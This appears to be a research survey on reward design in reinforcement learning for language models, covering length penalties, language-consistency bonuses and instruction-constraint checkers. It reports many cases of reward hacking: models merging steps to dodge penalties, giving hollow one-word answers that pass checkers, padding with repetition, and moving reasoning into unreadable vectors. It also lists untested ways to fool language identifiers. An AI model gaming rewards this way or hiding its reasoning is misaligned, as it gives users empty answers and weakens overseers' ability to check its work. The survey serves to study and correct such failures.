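A length budget penalizes only responses that exceed a set length, so it doesn't reward dropping reasoning that fits within the limit. The 400-token upper limit in *Chart-RVR* works this way. But a single budget suits some questions better than others. In Xie and colleagues' tests, a 60-token limit would have left a typical MultiArith response unchanged but cut a typical GSM-Hard response by more than a third. A budget also doesn't discourage padding below the limit.

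In Yeo and colleagues' reward, a wrong answer just short of the maximum length earns almost 0, but one more token can bring the reward down to −10. A soft limit would lower the reward gradually, and only near the maximum, for example over the last 2,000 tokens, so the model would receive smaller penalties before it reached the cutoff. This protects ordinary reasoning but saves little computing time, because responses that end well before the limit receive no penalty.

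A developer can also scale the length penalty by difficulty, so that each token is penalized less on questions the model usually gets wrong. On GSM-Hard, multiplying the penalty of 0.005 per token by the starting accuracy of 15.3% gives about 0.0008. Each token removed lowered accuracy by 0.0012, so shortening would have reduced the reward. But a smaller penalty also does less to discourage long wrong answers. A model could fill its responses to impossible questions with repetition, and Yeo and colleagues' model padded its responses to such questions.

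**Counting steps instead of tokens.** Step Pruner penalizes extra paragraphs, on the assumption that each paragraph is roughly one step of reasoning. It finds the correct response with the fewest paragraphs and subtracts 0.01 from another response's reward for each paragraph beyond that number. To check the assumption, Wu and colleagues had an LLM count the reasoning steps in 2,000 responses from the untrained model. The LLM's counts had a correlation of 0.66 with the number of paragraphs.

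When trained with a penalty on each paragraph, the model first removed redundant paragraphs and then began merging steps into longer paragraphs. Merging reduced the penalty without reducing the reasoning or the total length. The researchers therefore stop training once the total length stops falling. With a penalty of 0.1 per paragraph, the model learned to merge steps sooner and its final responses were longer.

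They also compared the paragraph penalty with a penalty of 0.001 per token:

| Test set | Accuracy, paragraph penalty | Accuracy, token penalty | Length, paragraph penalty | Length, token penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 50.0% | 40.0% | 4,502 | 3,165 |
| GPQA | 51.5% | 48.0% | 3,925 | 3,021 |
| MATH-500 | 92.0% | 64.2% | 1,353 | 598 |
| GSM8K | 89.0% | 66.6% | 344 | 92 |

The paragraph penalty looks far better, but the token penalty put more pressure on length. Under the token penalty, removing 1,000 tokens raised the reward as much as getting the answer right. Removing a paragraph under the paragraph penalty raised the reward only as much as removing ten tokens did under the token penalty, and most paragraphs are longer than ten tokens. A weaker token penalty might have done much better.

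### Whether people can still read the reasoning

Shorter reasoning is not always easier to follow. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that merged paragraphs may be harder to read. They also had an LLM label each sentence of the model's reasoning from before and after training with Step Pruner. After training, a larger share of sentences contained calculations or essential steps, and a smaller share explored alternatives or checked earlier work. Some of the lost checks were probably redundant, but checks can also help a reader spot a mistake.

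Accuracy doesn't reliably show whether a model's reasoning is still useful. Mule and colleagues fine-tuned their model on a small set of explanations from research papers and then trained it further with two variants of GRPO. Both versions reached 71.35% accuracy, but only one wrote coherent arguments. The other wrote less and less, and often gave superficial reasons, such as that one idea was "more recent" when the prompt contained no dates. Neither run had a length penalty, so pressure to be brief isn't the only cause of poor explanations.

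A penalty on written tokens can also lead a model to do some of its reasoning outside the text. Xie and colleagues built models that can replace several tokens of reasoning with a single vector, a list of numbers that the model feeds back to itself. In one run, they rewarded only correct answers, and the model used text for 83.1% of its reasoning positions. In another run, which also had a different training schedule, they penalised the share of reasoning written as text, and the figure was 33.2%.

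The two models solved 77.3% and 77.1% of the GSM8K problems, and the second used about half as many reasoning tokens across four test sets. Judged by accuracy and length, the second model is better, but two-thirds of its reasoning positions hold vectors that a person can't read directly. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of compression makes intermediate reasoning less visible.

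## Training experiments with language-identification rewards

Models rewarded only for correct answers often stop reasoning in the user's language. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B on school arithmetic in Ukrainian, rewarding only correctness. The share of Ukrainian words in the model's solutions to test questions fell from 83% to 0.3%, and 97% of the words were English after training. Accuracy on Ukrainian questions rose from 53.8% to 70.9%.

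Developers add a language-consistency reward to prevent this. Researchers have documented few exploits of such rewards so far, but the rewards often lower accuracy.

### Why correctness rewards change the language

A correctness check gives the same reward for a right answer in any language. If a model solves more problems in English, its English answers to a Ukrainian question will score above the group's average more often, so GRPO will make them more likely. Harder problems strengthen the effect. A small Qwen model trained on Korean school arithmetic wrote 94% of its words in Korean. With harder mathematics added to the training data, that share fell to 14.5%, while accuracy on the Korean version of MATH-500 rose from 27.1% to 46.7%.

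Code-switching, or mixing languages within one answer, can spread in the same way. Li, Xin and colleagues (*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, 2025) gave English mathematics problems to successive checkpoints from the GRPO training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They compared the scores of mixed and single-language answers with the average for their group.

| Training step | Share of answers that mix languages | Mixed answers, relative to average | Single-language answers, relative to average |
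|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | +0.118 | −0.039 |
| 400 | 65.6% | +0.047 | −0.091 |
| 600 | 57.8% | +0.107 | −0.148 |
| 800 | 73.4% | +0.064 | −0.176 |
| 1,200 | 85.9% | −0.007 | +0.049 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0 | None left |

Up to step 800, mixed answers scored above average, so GRPO would have reinforced them. Single-language answers scored higher than mixed ones at step 1,200, but few remained, and by step 1,800 there were none for training to reinforce. All the percentages are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that each row covers about 64 answers. If so, only nine answers at step 1,200 were in one language.

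A higher score doesn't prove that mixing helped. To test this, Li and colleagues restricted a larger model, QwQ-32B-Preview, to writing in Chinese when it replied to Chinese questions. Its accuracy fell by 5.6 points on MATH-500 but rose on questions from the Chinese college entrance examination. The team also compared solutions with and without particular language switches, some of which they had inserted. Of 2,144 switches in the MATH-500 test data, 241 turned a wrong answer into a right one, 204 did the reverse, and the other 79% made no difference. Li and colleagues call mixing a strategic behaviour, but these counts are also consistent with a habit that has a small net benefit.

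### How much the right language is worth

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, got a bonus equal to the share of words in its reasoning that were in the target language. The Ukrainian experiment used the same design with a weight of 0.5. Its program removed formulas and classified each remaining word by alphabet.

*Magistral* (2025), from Mistral AI, uses a yes-or-no test instead. The team translated 10% of its English training problems into six other languages. During training, they removed formulas and code, then ran fastText on the problem, the reasoning and the answer. If fastText identified the same language in all three, the model earned 0.1, compared with 0.1 for the correct format and 0.9 for a correct answer.

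In *ReasonXL*, Gurgurov, Röhr and colleagues (2026) used fastText to score the reasoning and the final output separately. They weighted these scores 0.6 and 0.4, multiplied the total by 0.2, and added the result to a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

Two other designs are all-or-nothing. Zhang and colleagues trained their model, M-Thinker, with a guardrail that gives −1 to any output in the wrong language. LANG, the method Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Language-Adaptive Hint Guidance*, gives a reward of 1 only if the language, format and answer are all correct, and 0 otherwise.

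A bonus keeps a model in the target language only if it outweighs the accuracy lost by not using English. If a correct answer earns c, the bonus is b, and accuracy is A₁ in English and A₂ in the target language, the target language pays when

b > c × (A₁ − A₂)

With the values in *Magistral*, the accuracy gap must be below 0.1/0.9, or about 11 points. In the Ukrainian experiment, the model trained with the bonus wrote 81.6% of its words in Ukrainian and reached 62.5% accuracy. At the experiment's weight of 0.5, it earns 0.625 + 0.5 × 0.816 = 1.03, whereas the English-writing model would have earned 0.71. At a weight of 0.1, both would have earned about 0.71, so the reward would not have favored Ukrainian.

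Zhang and colleagues compared a 0.1 bonus with their own all-or-nothing reward on models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The table shows averages for mathematics problems in the five languages used in training.

| Training | 1.5B: right language | 1.5B: accuracy | 7B: right language | 7B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 65.9% |
| Correctness plus 0.1 bonus | 0% | 46.8% | 76.0% | 56.6% |
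| M-Thinker, first round | 99.2% | 35.6% | 99.2% | 57.2% |
| M-Thinker, second round | 99.5% | 42.7% | 99.4% | 61.8% |

The small bonus failed completely on the smaller model. On the larger one it preserved French, Portuguese, Japanese and Thai in at least 90% of answers, but Korean in none. The 11-point rule explains only some of these results. Staying in French or Portuguese lowered the test score by 8 and 5 points, but the model also stayed in Japanese and Thai, which lowered it by 19 and 16. The gaps may have been smaller on the training questions, which determine the reward.

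### Recovering the lost accuracy

The strict penalty fixed the language but reduced the smaller model's accuracy to 31.7%, compared with 50.0% when it was rewarded for correctness alone. Adding the LLM-judged reward for matching an English solution raised accuracy to 35.6%, but the gain disappeared with a weaker judge. A second round of training helped more, leaving the smaller model 7 points behind its correctness-only version and the larger one 4 points behind. These gaps probably understate the loss in accuracy, because the correctness-only model had just one round of training.

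When a model rarely solves a question in Thai, nearly all its answers earn 0, so the model has little to learn from. In LANG, Fan and colleagues therefore began each prompt with part of a worked solution in the right language and gradually shortened this hint to nothing. In a pilot run that kept the hints throughout, training reward was higher but test results were worse, and the model repeated itself more.

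On a multilingual mathematics test, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with rewards for correctness and format answered 3.3% of questions correctly in the right language. Adding a language reward raised this to 26.3%, and LANG reached 28.6%, so most of the improvement came from the language reward. The original model had answered 23.8% correctly, counting answers in any language.

*ReasonXL* began with ordinary fine-tuning on translated solutions, which taught two models to reason in German, Italian, Spanish or French but lowered their average scores in all eight cases. GRPO then recovered much of the loss. In Italian, the 3-billion-parameter model ended with an average score of 70.2, compared with 64.9 for the original model reasoning in English. In Spanish, the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 69.9 to 57.6. The original models hadn't had the same extra training in English, so these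 comparisons don't isolate the effect of changing the language.

A language reward can reduce performance only slightly when the model already reasons well in the target language. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) tested the reward on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The model's language consistency declined over training without the reward and stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores were about the same with the reward, and coding scores fell slightly.

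A language reward can also fail when it is combined with larger rewards. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) describes models that use English documents to answer questions in languages such as Thai and Korean. Answering in the right language earned 0.5, while an LLM judge's score and overlap with a reference answer could earn up to 1 each. Training on these rewards alone lowered language consistency by up to 27 points. Adding a penalty for departing from a stronger model's word choices prevented the large drops. The language reward may have had too little influence, as the translation score did when Ichihara and colleagues' Llama model stopped writing Chinese.

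### How the identifier can fail

The clearest documented case of a model fooling a language identifier comes from the flawed-checker experiments by Egashira and colleagues, in which OLMo used repetitive English words. OLMo had to mislead the identifier to earn a reward for an English answer, whereas a model trained with a language-consistency reward can earn it simply by writing in the requested language.

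There are no reports of a model earning the bonus with empty text or text in the wrong language in the language-consistency experiments described here. However, Zhang et al., Fan et al. and Gurgurov et al. each measured success with the same identifier that supplied the reward, so an output that wrongly earned the bonus during training would also have passed the evaluation. The accuracy results do rule out widespread nonsense output.

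Several other exploits are possible but undocumented in these experiments:

- **Short answers.** *Distill Where the Student Goes* skips the language check for strings under 10 characters because the identifier is unreliable on them. If a developer gives skipped answers full credit, very short answers become a way around the check. If skipped answers get no credit, a correct name or date loses the bonus. One version of the Ukrainian bonus required more than 10 words, to avoid rewarding trivial replies.
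- **Formulas and code.** Developers remove these so that "sin" or a variable name doesn't count as English. A model could then put English sentences in code comments or in the text parts of formulas, where the identifier never sees them.
- **Related languages.** The program in the Ukrainian experiment recognises the Cyrillic alphabet, so it would accept Russian as Ukrainian.

Names and technical terms are more likely to cause the opposite error, a lower reward for text that is readable in the target language. In one example from the Ukrainian paper, a Korean solution has English headings such as "Initial Investment" but is otherwise easy to follow. A reward based on word counts falls slightly for each English word. A single label for the whole text may ignore the headings, but it may also miss an entire English paragraph. Gurgurov and colleagues checked paragraphs separately when they cleaned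 their training data, but their reward scored the reasoning as a whole.

A reward for the share of words in the target language also does little to discourage frequent brief switches. When Li and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 on Chinese problems, 0.38% of its tokens were in another language, compared with 0.82% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained without the language reward. But R1 switched languages 4.39 times per problem, compared with 0.21 for R1-Zero. The two models' training also differed in other ways, so the reward may not explain the contrast.

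Language identifiers can miss fluent but irrelevant text in the right language, though none of these experiments reported that training increased it. In *ReasonXL*, between 3.1% and 4.4% of the translated samples included the translator's own instructions, copied into the text in the target language, and the team needed a separate rule to find them. The team also had to exempt prompts that asked for another language. If a German user asks for a letter in English, a reward for matching the user's language penalises the correct response.

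### Why a small bonus is hard to abuse

A response in the requested language already receives the full bonus, so a model that can write in that language gains nothing by gaming the metric. FKGL, by contrast, keeps rewarding shorter sentences after they have stopped helping readers.

The correctness check also limits the reward for fluent nonsense. In *Magistral*, a well-formatted answer earns 1.1 if it is correct and in the right language, 1.0 if it is correct but in the wrong language, and 0.2 if it is fluent nonsense in the right language.

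Training can still reinforce nonsense on questions that the model never solves, because the rewards for those answers differ only by the language bonus. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each question's rewards, which makes this small difference count as much as a difference in correctness would. *Magistral* divides by the standard deviation of a larger batch instead, so a difference of 0.1 remains one-ninth as large as a difference of 0.9.

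M-Thinker's penalty is riskier in this respect, because it ranks nonsense in the right language above a correct answer in English. Zhang and colleagues reduced the risk by training only on questions for which at least one of eight sampled answers was both correct and in the right language.

All these protections depend on an accurate correctness check. A developer who used the same bonus for essays or general advice would need something else to penalise fluent, empty text.

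### Whether the lost accuracy is the metric's fault

If the identifier's mistakes caused most of the lost accuracy, methods that don't use an identifier should avoid the loss. The Ukrainian experiment included two such methods: lowering the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words rarer, and training on questions in four languages.

| Method | Accuracy | Ukrainian words |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | 70.9% | 0.3% |
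| Share-of-words bonus | 62.5% | 81.6% |
| Bonus for mostly Ukrainian text | 62.1% | 85.0% |
| Discarding mostly English samples | 63.8% | 88.0% |
| Lower temperature | 65.6% | 81.2% |
| Training on four languages | 63.5% | 79.6% |

Every method that preserved Ukrainian scored 5 to 9 points lower than the correctness-only run, so most of the loss seems to come from reasoning in a language the model is weaker in. The bonus may have added a little, since lowering the temperature preserved about as much Ukrainian and lost 3 points less.

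A strict identifier can also discourage useful borrowings. Li and colleagues give the example of a Chinese solution that uses the English word "undefined" because the Chinese equivalents are more ambiguous. A bilingual mathematician might prefer that solution, in which case a reward for using only Chinese would measure the wrong thing.

For someone who can't read English, reasoning they can check may be worth losing a few points of accuracy. Other users may only need the answer and a short explanation in their own language. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* suggests a compromise in which the model reasons internally, then gives a concise explanation in the user's language. A language reward could apply only to that explanation, but the user would have to trust that it matched the reasoning.

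## Training experiments with instruction checkers

Constraint checkers, unlike language-consistency rewards, are often used without a check that the answer is correct. They test the requirements in users' open-ended requests, such as for a recipe or a story, and no program can check whether a story is what the user wanted. Models trained on these checks alone meet more constraints but answer the requests less well.

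### From benchmark to reward

Constraint checkers began as a way to evaluate models. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval because human evaluation was slow and hard to reproduce, and LLM judges could be biased. Each of its 541 prompts combines a request with one or more of 25 types of instruction. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requires fewer than 487 words. The sample response names John Gamgee, London and 1876, but the program only counts words, so a response with the wrong name would also pass.

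A model that has never been trained on the checks will normally still attempt to answer the question, but training on them creates an incentive to stop.

*Tulu 3* (2024) used the checkers as rewards. The team added IFEval's constraints to existing instructions to make 14,973 prompts and mixed them with about as many mathematics problems. A response earned 10 if it passed and 0 if it failed, minus a KL penalty. IFEval accuracy rose slightly, from 81.1% to 82.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 82.6% to 83.2% for the 70-billion-parameter model.

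General quality held up in these final models. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 33.5 to 34.5. That benchmark uses an LLM judge to compare answers with GPT-4 Turbo's and corrects for length. Other runs reached 84.8% on IFEval but tended to do worse on other benchmarks, and average scores dropped as models moved further from their starting point. The team avoided most of this damage by choosing among saved versions of the model.

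In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained more intensively on a wider range of constraints. They suspected that models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 constraint types, so they wrote 58 new types for a test, IFBench, and another 29 for a training set, IFTrain. They trained the smaller Tülu model with GRPO, starting from the version not yet trained on checkers. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% and its IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%, but its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

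One prompt was a question about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to earn the most profit. The response also had to include at least 972 words, six highlighted passages and the words "call", "implement", "physical", "shoulder" and "interview". The trained model wrote those five words in bold over and over and never mentioned flowers or prices.

### What happens to the answers

When a prompt sets no minimum length, the answers get shorter during training. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain with a reward of 1 for meeting every constraint in the prompt and 1/256 otherwise. By step 180, the reward had levelled off at 1 and the median answer to held-out prompts had fallen from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390, the median was 18 words, and 38% of answers scored at least 0.8 with fewer than 30 words.

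One of those prompts was for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911–12 revolution, with no word repeated more than four times. The model answered "China" and received a full score. Another was to find how many solutions an equation had, using quotation marks nested three deep. The model counted past 400 in nested quotation marks without solving the equation.

A policy can reach such answers gradually, because many constraints are easier to meet in a shorter text. Suppose each word has a 1% chance of breaking a constraint. A 114-word text then passes 32% of the time, a 28-word text 75%, and an 18-word text 83%. Every cut raises the expected reward, and the checker does not penalize the lost content.

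After 180 steps, the model had gained 16.0 points on IFBench but lost 1.8 on AdvancedIF, which grades responses against criteria written by experts, and 0.8 on ComplexBench, which also covers content. These losses are small compared with the sharp drop in length. The model may have learned to skimp mainly on prompts with the kinds of constraint it saw in training.

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of quality more directly. They trained five model configurations (two sizes of Qwen3, each with and without written reasoning, and the same Tülu model) on 95,373 prompts with constraints from IFEval and IFTrain. An LLM judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated from 1 to 10 how well each response answered the request. On IFBench, average constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while average quality fell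 from 4.51 to 2.96.

Some of this fall may come from following the constraints themselves. IFBench includes constraints such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, which a good summary would not do. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model passed the check both before and after training. For example, the untrained Qwen3-1.7B explained a piece of code in three sentences without repeating any word more than five times, while the trained model's whole explanation was "config".

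Three of IFTrain's 29 constraints may teach the policy to ignore requests, because they tell it to copy out text without answering or following it. Ignoring the request is correct under those constraints, but a checker cannot teach the policy that doing so is wrong elsewhere.

### Adding a judge of the answer

The obvious remedy is to reward the answer as well. Pyatkin and colleagues added a learned reward model, which scored each response that had earned something from the checkers. If V is the checkers' reward and S the learned score, the total is

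- V + 1 if V is above 0 and S is above 7
- V − 0.5 if V is above 0 and S is 7 or less
- V if V is 0 or less

The threshold of 7 is roughly the reward model's average score.

| Tülu model, 8 billion parameters | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Checkers only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Checkers plus learned reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The addition recovered most of the lost quality but erased about three-quarters of the gain on IFBench. It also left some of the original incentive in place, since with a single constraint worth 1, a bad answer that passes gets a reward of 0.5, while an excellent answer that fails gets 0.

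*Tulu 3* advises against adding a reward model's scores because they made results noisier. The tests used school arithmetic, where checking the final answer already covers most of what a user wants, so the advice doesn't carry over to open-ended requests.

In *VerIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) used programs to check constraints on length, format and keywords, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B to judge those on style and content. The reward was the average of the two pass-or-fail results. The table shows the results of removing parts of this reward. Multi-IF tests instructions over several turns of conversation, and CFBench covers a broad range of constraints.

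| Source of the reward | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Programs only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
| LLM only, for style and content | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| LLM only, for every constraint | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| Programs and LLM | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |

The programs-only reward was the only one that lowered a score. About 78% of the constraints in the training data concerned style or content, so the programs didn't check most of what the prompts asked for, and the drop isn't clean evidence of hacking. The ablation does show that programs are worth keeping, because QwQ-32B was poor at judging keyword and length constraints, which a few lines of code can check exactly.

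With the full reward, the model's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 7.9 to 22.0, whereas Pyatkin and colleagues had seen a large fall. A second model's score fell slightly, from 16.6 to 15.5. The judge may not be the only reason the scores didn't collapse. Peng and colleagues derived their constraints from existing good responses, so a proper answer could usually satisfy them all. IFTrain's constraints have no such connection to the request and conflict with it more often. The judge also took up about 80% of each training step's time.

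QwQ-32B checked whether a response met the constraints, but not whether it fulfilled the request. *IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) added that second check. An LLM works out what the user wants and decides whether the response provides it. The response earns 1 only if it passes this test and meets every constraint, so one that meets the constraints without fulfilling the request earns no more than a good answer that breaks a constraint.

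Goldstein and colleagues' training set, LIFT-Train, asks for documents on given topics, and an LLM judge tests whether each section covers specified points. Following the outline counts for 10% of the reward. The other 90% includes the judge's checks and a similar number of checks by programs on language, capital letters and keywords. Under this formula, a document that passed all the programs' checks and none of the judge's could still earn roughly half the reward, although Goldstein and colleagues write that a well-formatted but empty document earns almost nothing.

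Even so, the policy didn't take that route. Median answer length stayed between 389 and 534 words, and no high-scoring answer had fewer than 30 words. Training on LIFT-Train avoided the damage, with AdvancedIF rising by 0.9 points and ComplexBench by 0.3. But the model didn't learn much about IFBench's constraints, since its IFBench score rose by only 0.8 points, compared with 16.0 for training on IFTrain.

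The two training sets differ in more than the content score, so Goldstein and colleagues ran a control using a "flat" version of LIFT-Train, which has no outline and applies every constraint to the whole response, as IFTrain does, but still scores content. Answers again didn't shrink. This rules out the outline as the explanation, but the flat version's prompts are still for documents on encyclopaedia topics, which call for longer answers than IFTrain's prompts do. Training on IFTrain's own prompts with and without a content score would be a better test.

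### Using the model's own expectations

Yoon and colleagues looked for a remedy that needs no judge. Call the request x, the constraint c and the response y. The ideal response is the one that is most probable given both the request and the constraint, and Bayes' rule splits that probability into parts:

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The denominator is the same for every response, so the best response is the one that maximises

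log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

The checkers test the first term, which is high when the response meets the constraint. They omit the second, which measures how probable the response would be as a reply to the request alone. "Config" is a very improbable reply to someone who wants a function explained, so including the second term would greatly lower its score.

To estimate this term, Yoon and colleagues gave the request, without the constraint, to a frozen copy of the starting model and averaged the log-probabilities it assigned to the response's tokens. Training Qwen3-1.7B on the checkers lowered this average from −1.50 to −5.91, so the typical token probability fell from 22% to 0.3%.

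The team caused a different failure when it simply added a bonus of 0.1 × e^(average log-probability) to the reward for each response that passed at least one check. The model learned to repeat itself, because a phrase becomes easy to predict once it has appeared several times. Average length rose from 485 tokens to 1,677, and quality fell to 1.91, lower than with the checkers alone.

The model can exploit the bonus because it depends on the average log-probability per token. Suppose a 100-token answer averages −1.5 and the model adds 900 tokens of repetition that average −0.1. The overall average rises to −0.24, and the bonus grows from 0.022 to 0.079, even though the total log-probability, the quantity Bayes' rule uses, falls from −150 to −240. Rewarding the total instead would favor the shortest answers, since every extra token lowers it.

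Yoon and colleagues' method, CALIF, therefore rewards responses whose likelihood falls within a range, rather than favoring the highest likelihood. Before training, the starting model writes one response to the request with the constraint and one without it. The limits of the range are the average log-probabilities of these two responses, given the request alone.

| Likelihood of the new response | Reward |
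|---|---|
| Below that of the constrained response | Checkers' reward |
| Between the two | Checkers' reward, plus 0.1 if any constraint passes |
| Above that of the unconstrained response | 0 |

Under the lower limit, an answer gets no bonus if it fits the request less well than the starting model's own attempt. The upper limit prevents repetition from increasing the reward. If the constrained response is the more likely of the two, there is no bonus, and only the upper limit applies.

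Across the five configurations, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98% to 34.64% and quality slightly, from 4.51 to 4.59. The tests on Qwen3-1.7B show what each limit contributes.

| Reward | Constraints satisfied | Quality | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Checkers only | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Direct likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
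| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.0% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.7% | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |

The bonus works even though it is surprisingly small. An answer that passes the checker with little substance still gets a reward of 1, compared with 1.1 for a proper answer, and quality held up even when the team cut the bonus to 0.001. This is probably because GRPO's scaling gives even a tiny bonus full weight when the answers in a group otherwise get the same reward.

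CALIF kept less than half of the checkers' gain in constraint satisfaction. Some of the missing gain came from replies that passed the checks only superficially. But the upper limit may also discard good answers, because it comes from a single sample. A reply drawn from the same distribution has an even chance of being more likely than that sample, in which case it would receive no reward even if it met every constraint. Setting the limits from eight samples gave similar results.

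A stronger KL penalty was a poor substitute. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, IFTrain-style training kept Qwen3-1.7B's quality score at 3.98 but raised constraint satisfaction only from 22.2% to 23.0%.

### Whether the LLM judges can be trusted

Most of the quality scores in these experiments come from LLM judges, and neither Pyatkin and colleagues nor Yoon and colleagues report human ratings of their trained models. A judge biased toward long answers would give lower scores to a model whose answers had become shorter. This bias can't explain all the scores, since the repetitive answers from the direct likelihood bonus were the longest and got the lowest score.

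Other evidence doesn't depend on a judge. The fall in median length was measured by counting words, and "China" is clearly not a chapter of a history. Guo and colleagues counted hollow answers with fixed rules they call trip wires. For example, one prompt asks for a blog title in double angle brackets, and the rule detects responses that copy the placeholder "<<title>>" instead of supplying a title. The trip wires don't affect the reward, so the policy has no incentive to avoid them. When programs were the only source of reward, the model triggered trip wires on up to 65.7% of the trap prompts, and a KL penalty didn't prevent high rates. Adding the check of the user's intent reduced the rate sharply, even when the judge had only 7 billion parameters.

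LLM judges are more worrying when used as rewards, because a policy can learn to exploit their mistakes. Goldstein and colleagues compared their judge with human labels on 305 response-requirement pairs. It rejected only 6 of the 227 pairs that people accepted, but it passed 45 of the 78 that people rejected. LIFT-Train raised the model's score on the team's own benchmark from 42.3 to 82.2, but this same lenient judge helped grade both the training and the test. So the small gains on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench are a better guide to how much the model improved.

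CALIF doesn't have this problem, because its training used no judge. It also did better than the starting model in 40 of 45 comparisons on three outside benchmarks, including AdvancedIF and ComplexBench. A model trained on the checkers alone did so in 14. The comparisons aren't independent, because several measures come from the same responses, but the difference is large.

### Whether larger models would do the same

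The clearest damage appeared in models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and the runs with larger models don't show whether size would prevent it. Guo and colleagues raised a 32-billion-parameter model's IFEval accuracy from 79.5% to 87.4% with almost no change in its general abilities, but they used the intent check. The 70-billion-parameter Tülu model trained on checkers and mathematics alone, but it stayed so close to its starting point that it had little opportunity to learn an exploit.

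Yoon and colleagues found the largest loss of quality on the constraints that were hardest for their starting models. A more capable model can more often meet a constraint and still answer the request, so hollow answers would have less of an advantage, but developers who write harder constraints for stronger models may bring back the conflict between the two goals. Yoon and colleagues also found high constraint scores alongside weak answers in frontier models and in the released OLMo 3 models, so the pattern isn't confined to small training experiments.

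## Evidence from released models and developers' reports

Hollow answers like those from the small training runs also occur in released models. It is harder to tell how much they result from training on constraint checkers, because most developers of frontier models don't publish their full training mixtures.

### Frontier models with and without a constraint

Yoon and colleagues gave frontier models the requests from IFBench with and without the benchmark's constraint. A program tested whether each reply met the constraint. Three LLM judges, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, rated how well each reply answered the request on a scale from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

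All the models answered well when they received the request alone. Adding a constraint lowered answer quality, and it fell most in the models that met the most constraints. As a result, models that met more constraints tended to give worse answers.

DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a full explanation that the judges rated 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and its rating fell to 2.00. The program passed this reply. A full explanation can also contain exactly five numbers, so the constraint doesn't explain the loss. The researchers picked out this single example, so it shows that a frontier model can fail this way, but not how often.

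Public rankings can count such a reply as a success. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures instruction following only by constraint satisfaction on IFBench, and several frontier developers do the same in their technical reports. A developer who relies on this score could choose a model version that gives emptier answers and see only an improvement.

### OLMo 3 before and after reinforcement learning

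Frontier models differ in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The OLMo 3 family allows a closer comparison, because its developer released versions from before and after RLVR. Yoon and colleagues tested three such pairs. In each pair, the later version met more constraints but answered the requests less well. The earlier version also assigned lower probability to the later version's replies, given the request alone. The small models the team trained on checkers had changed in the same three ways.

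OLMo 3's reinforcement learning also included other tasks, which may have changed how the models answer. The three pairs come from one developer and one model family, so they are not independent tests. Training another copy on the same mixture without the constraint prompts would show what the checkers contributed.

Some of the loss may also be unavoidable when a model obeys the constraints. Suppose an unconstrained answer scores 9 and the best possible answer under an awkward constraint scores 5. A model that obeys the constraint 40% of the time averages 7.4, while one that obeys it 80% of the time averages 5.8. The second model scores lower on quality, although neither has gamed anything. This is more likely because the judges are told to consider depth and creativity, so a reply that has to be short or oddly worded will lose marks even if it is the best one possible under the constraint.

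In Yoon and colleagues' own small models, answers also got worse on prompts where the models had already passed the check, so a rise in obedience can't explain all the loss. The same breakdown for OLMo 3 would be more informative than its average scores.

DeepSeek V4 Pro's reply about five numbers is even harder to link to its training. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company first trained separate specialist models with GRPO, using simple rule-based verifiers or test cases for tasks that are easy to check and a language model that grades answers against written criteria for the rest. It then trained the final model to match the output probabilities of more than ten specialists. A habit that one specialist learned from a checker could have passed to the final model this way, but the reply could also have another origin.

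### Exploits that developers found in training

Developers' reports give more direct evidence of what causes exploits, because developers can see both the reward and the outputs. But they can report only the exploits they noticed, so their reports probably understate the problem.

*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the company T-Tech runs for more than 200 internal applications and that handles 116 million requests a month. Mistakes in following instructions and formats had caused 37.9% of the failures in the company's traffic, so the team trained a version of Qwen3-32B with constraint checkers in Russian. The model soon learned to write minimal, "semantically empty" answers that passed the checks. The same failure appeared in experiments by Pyatkin and colleagues and by Goldstein and colleagues, but here it happened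 while a company was building a product.

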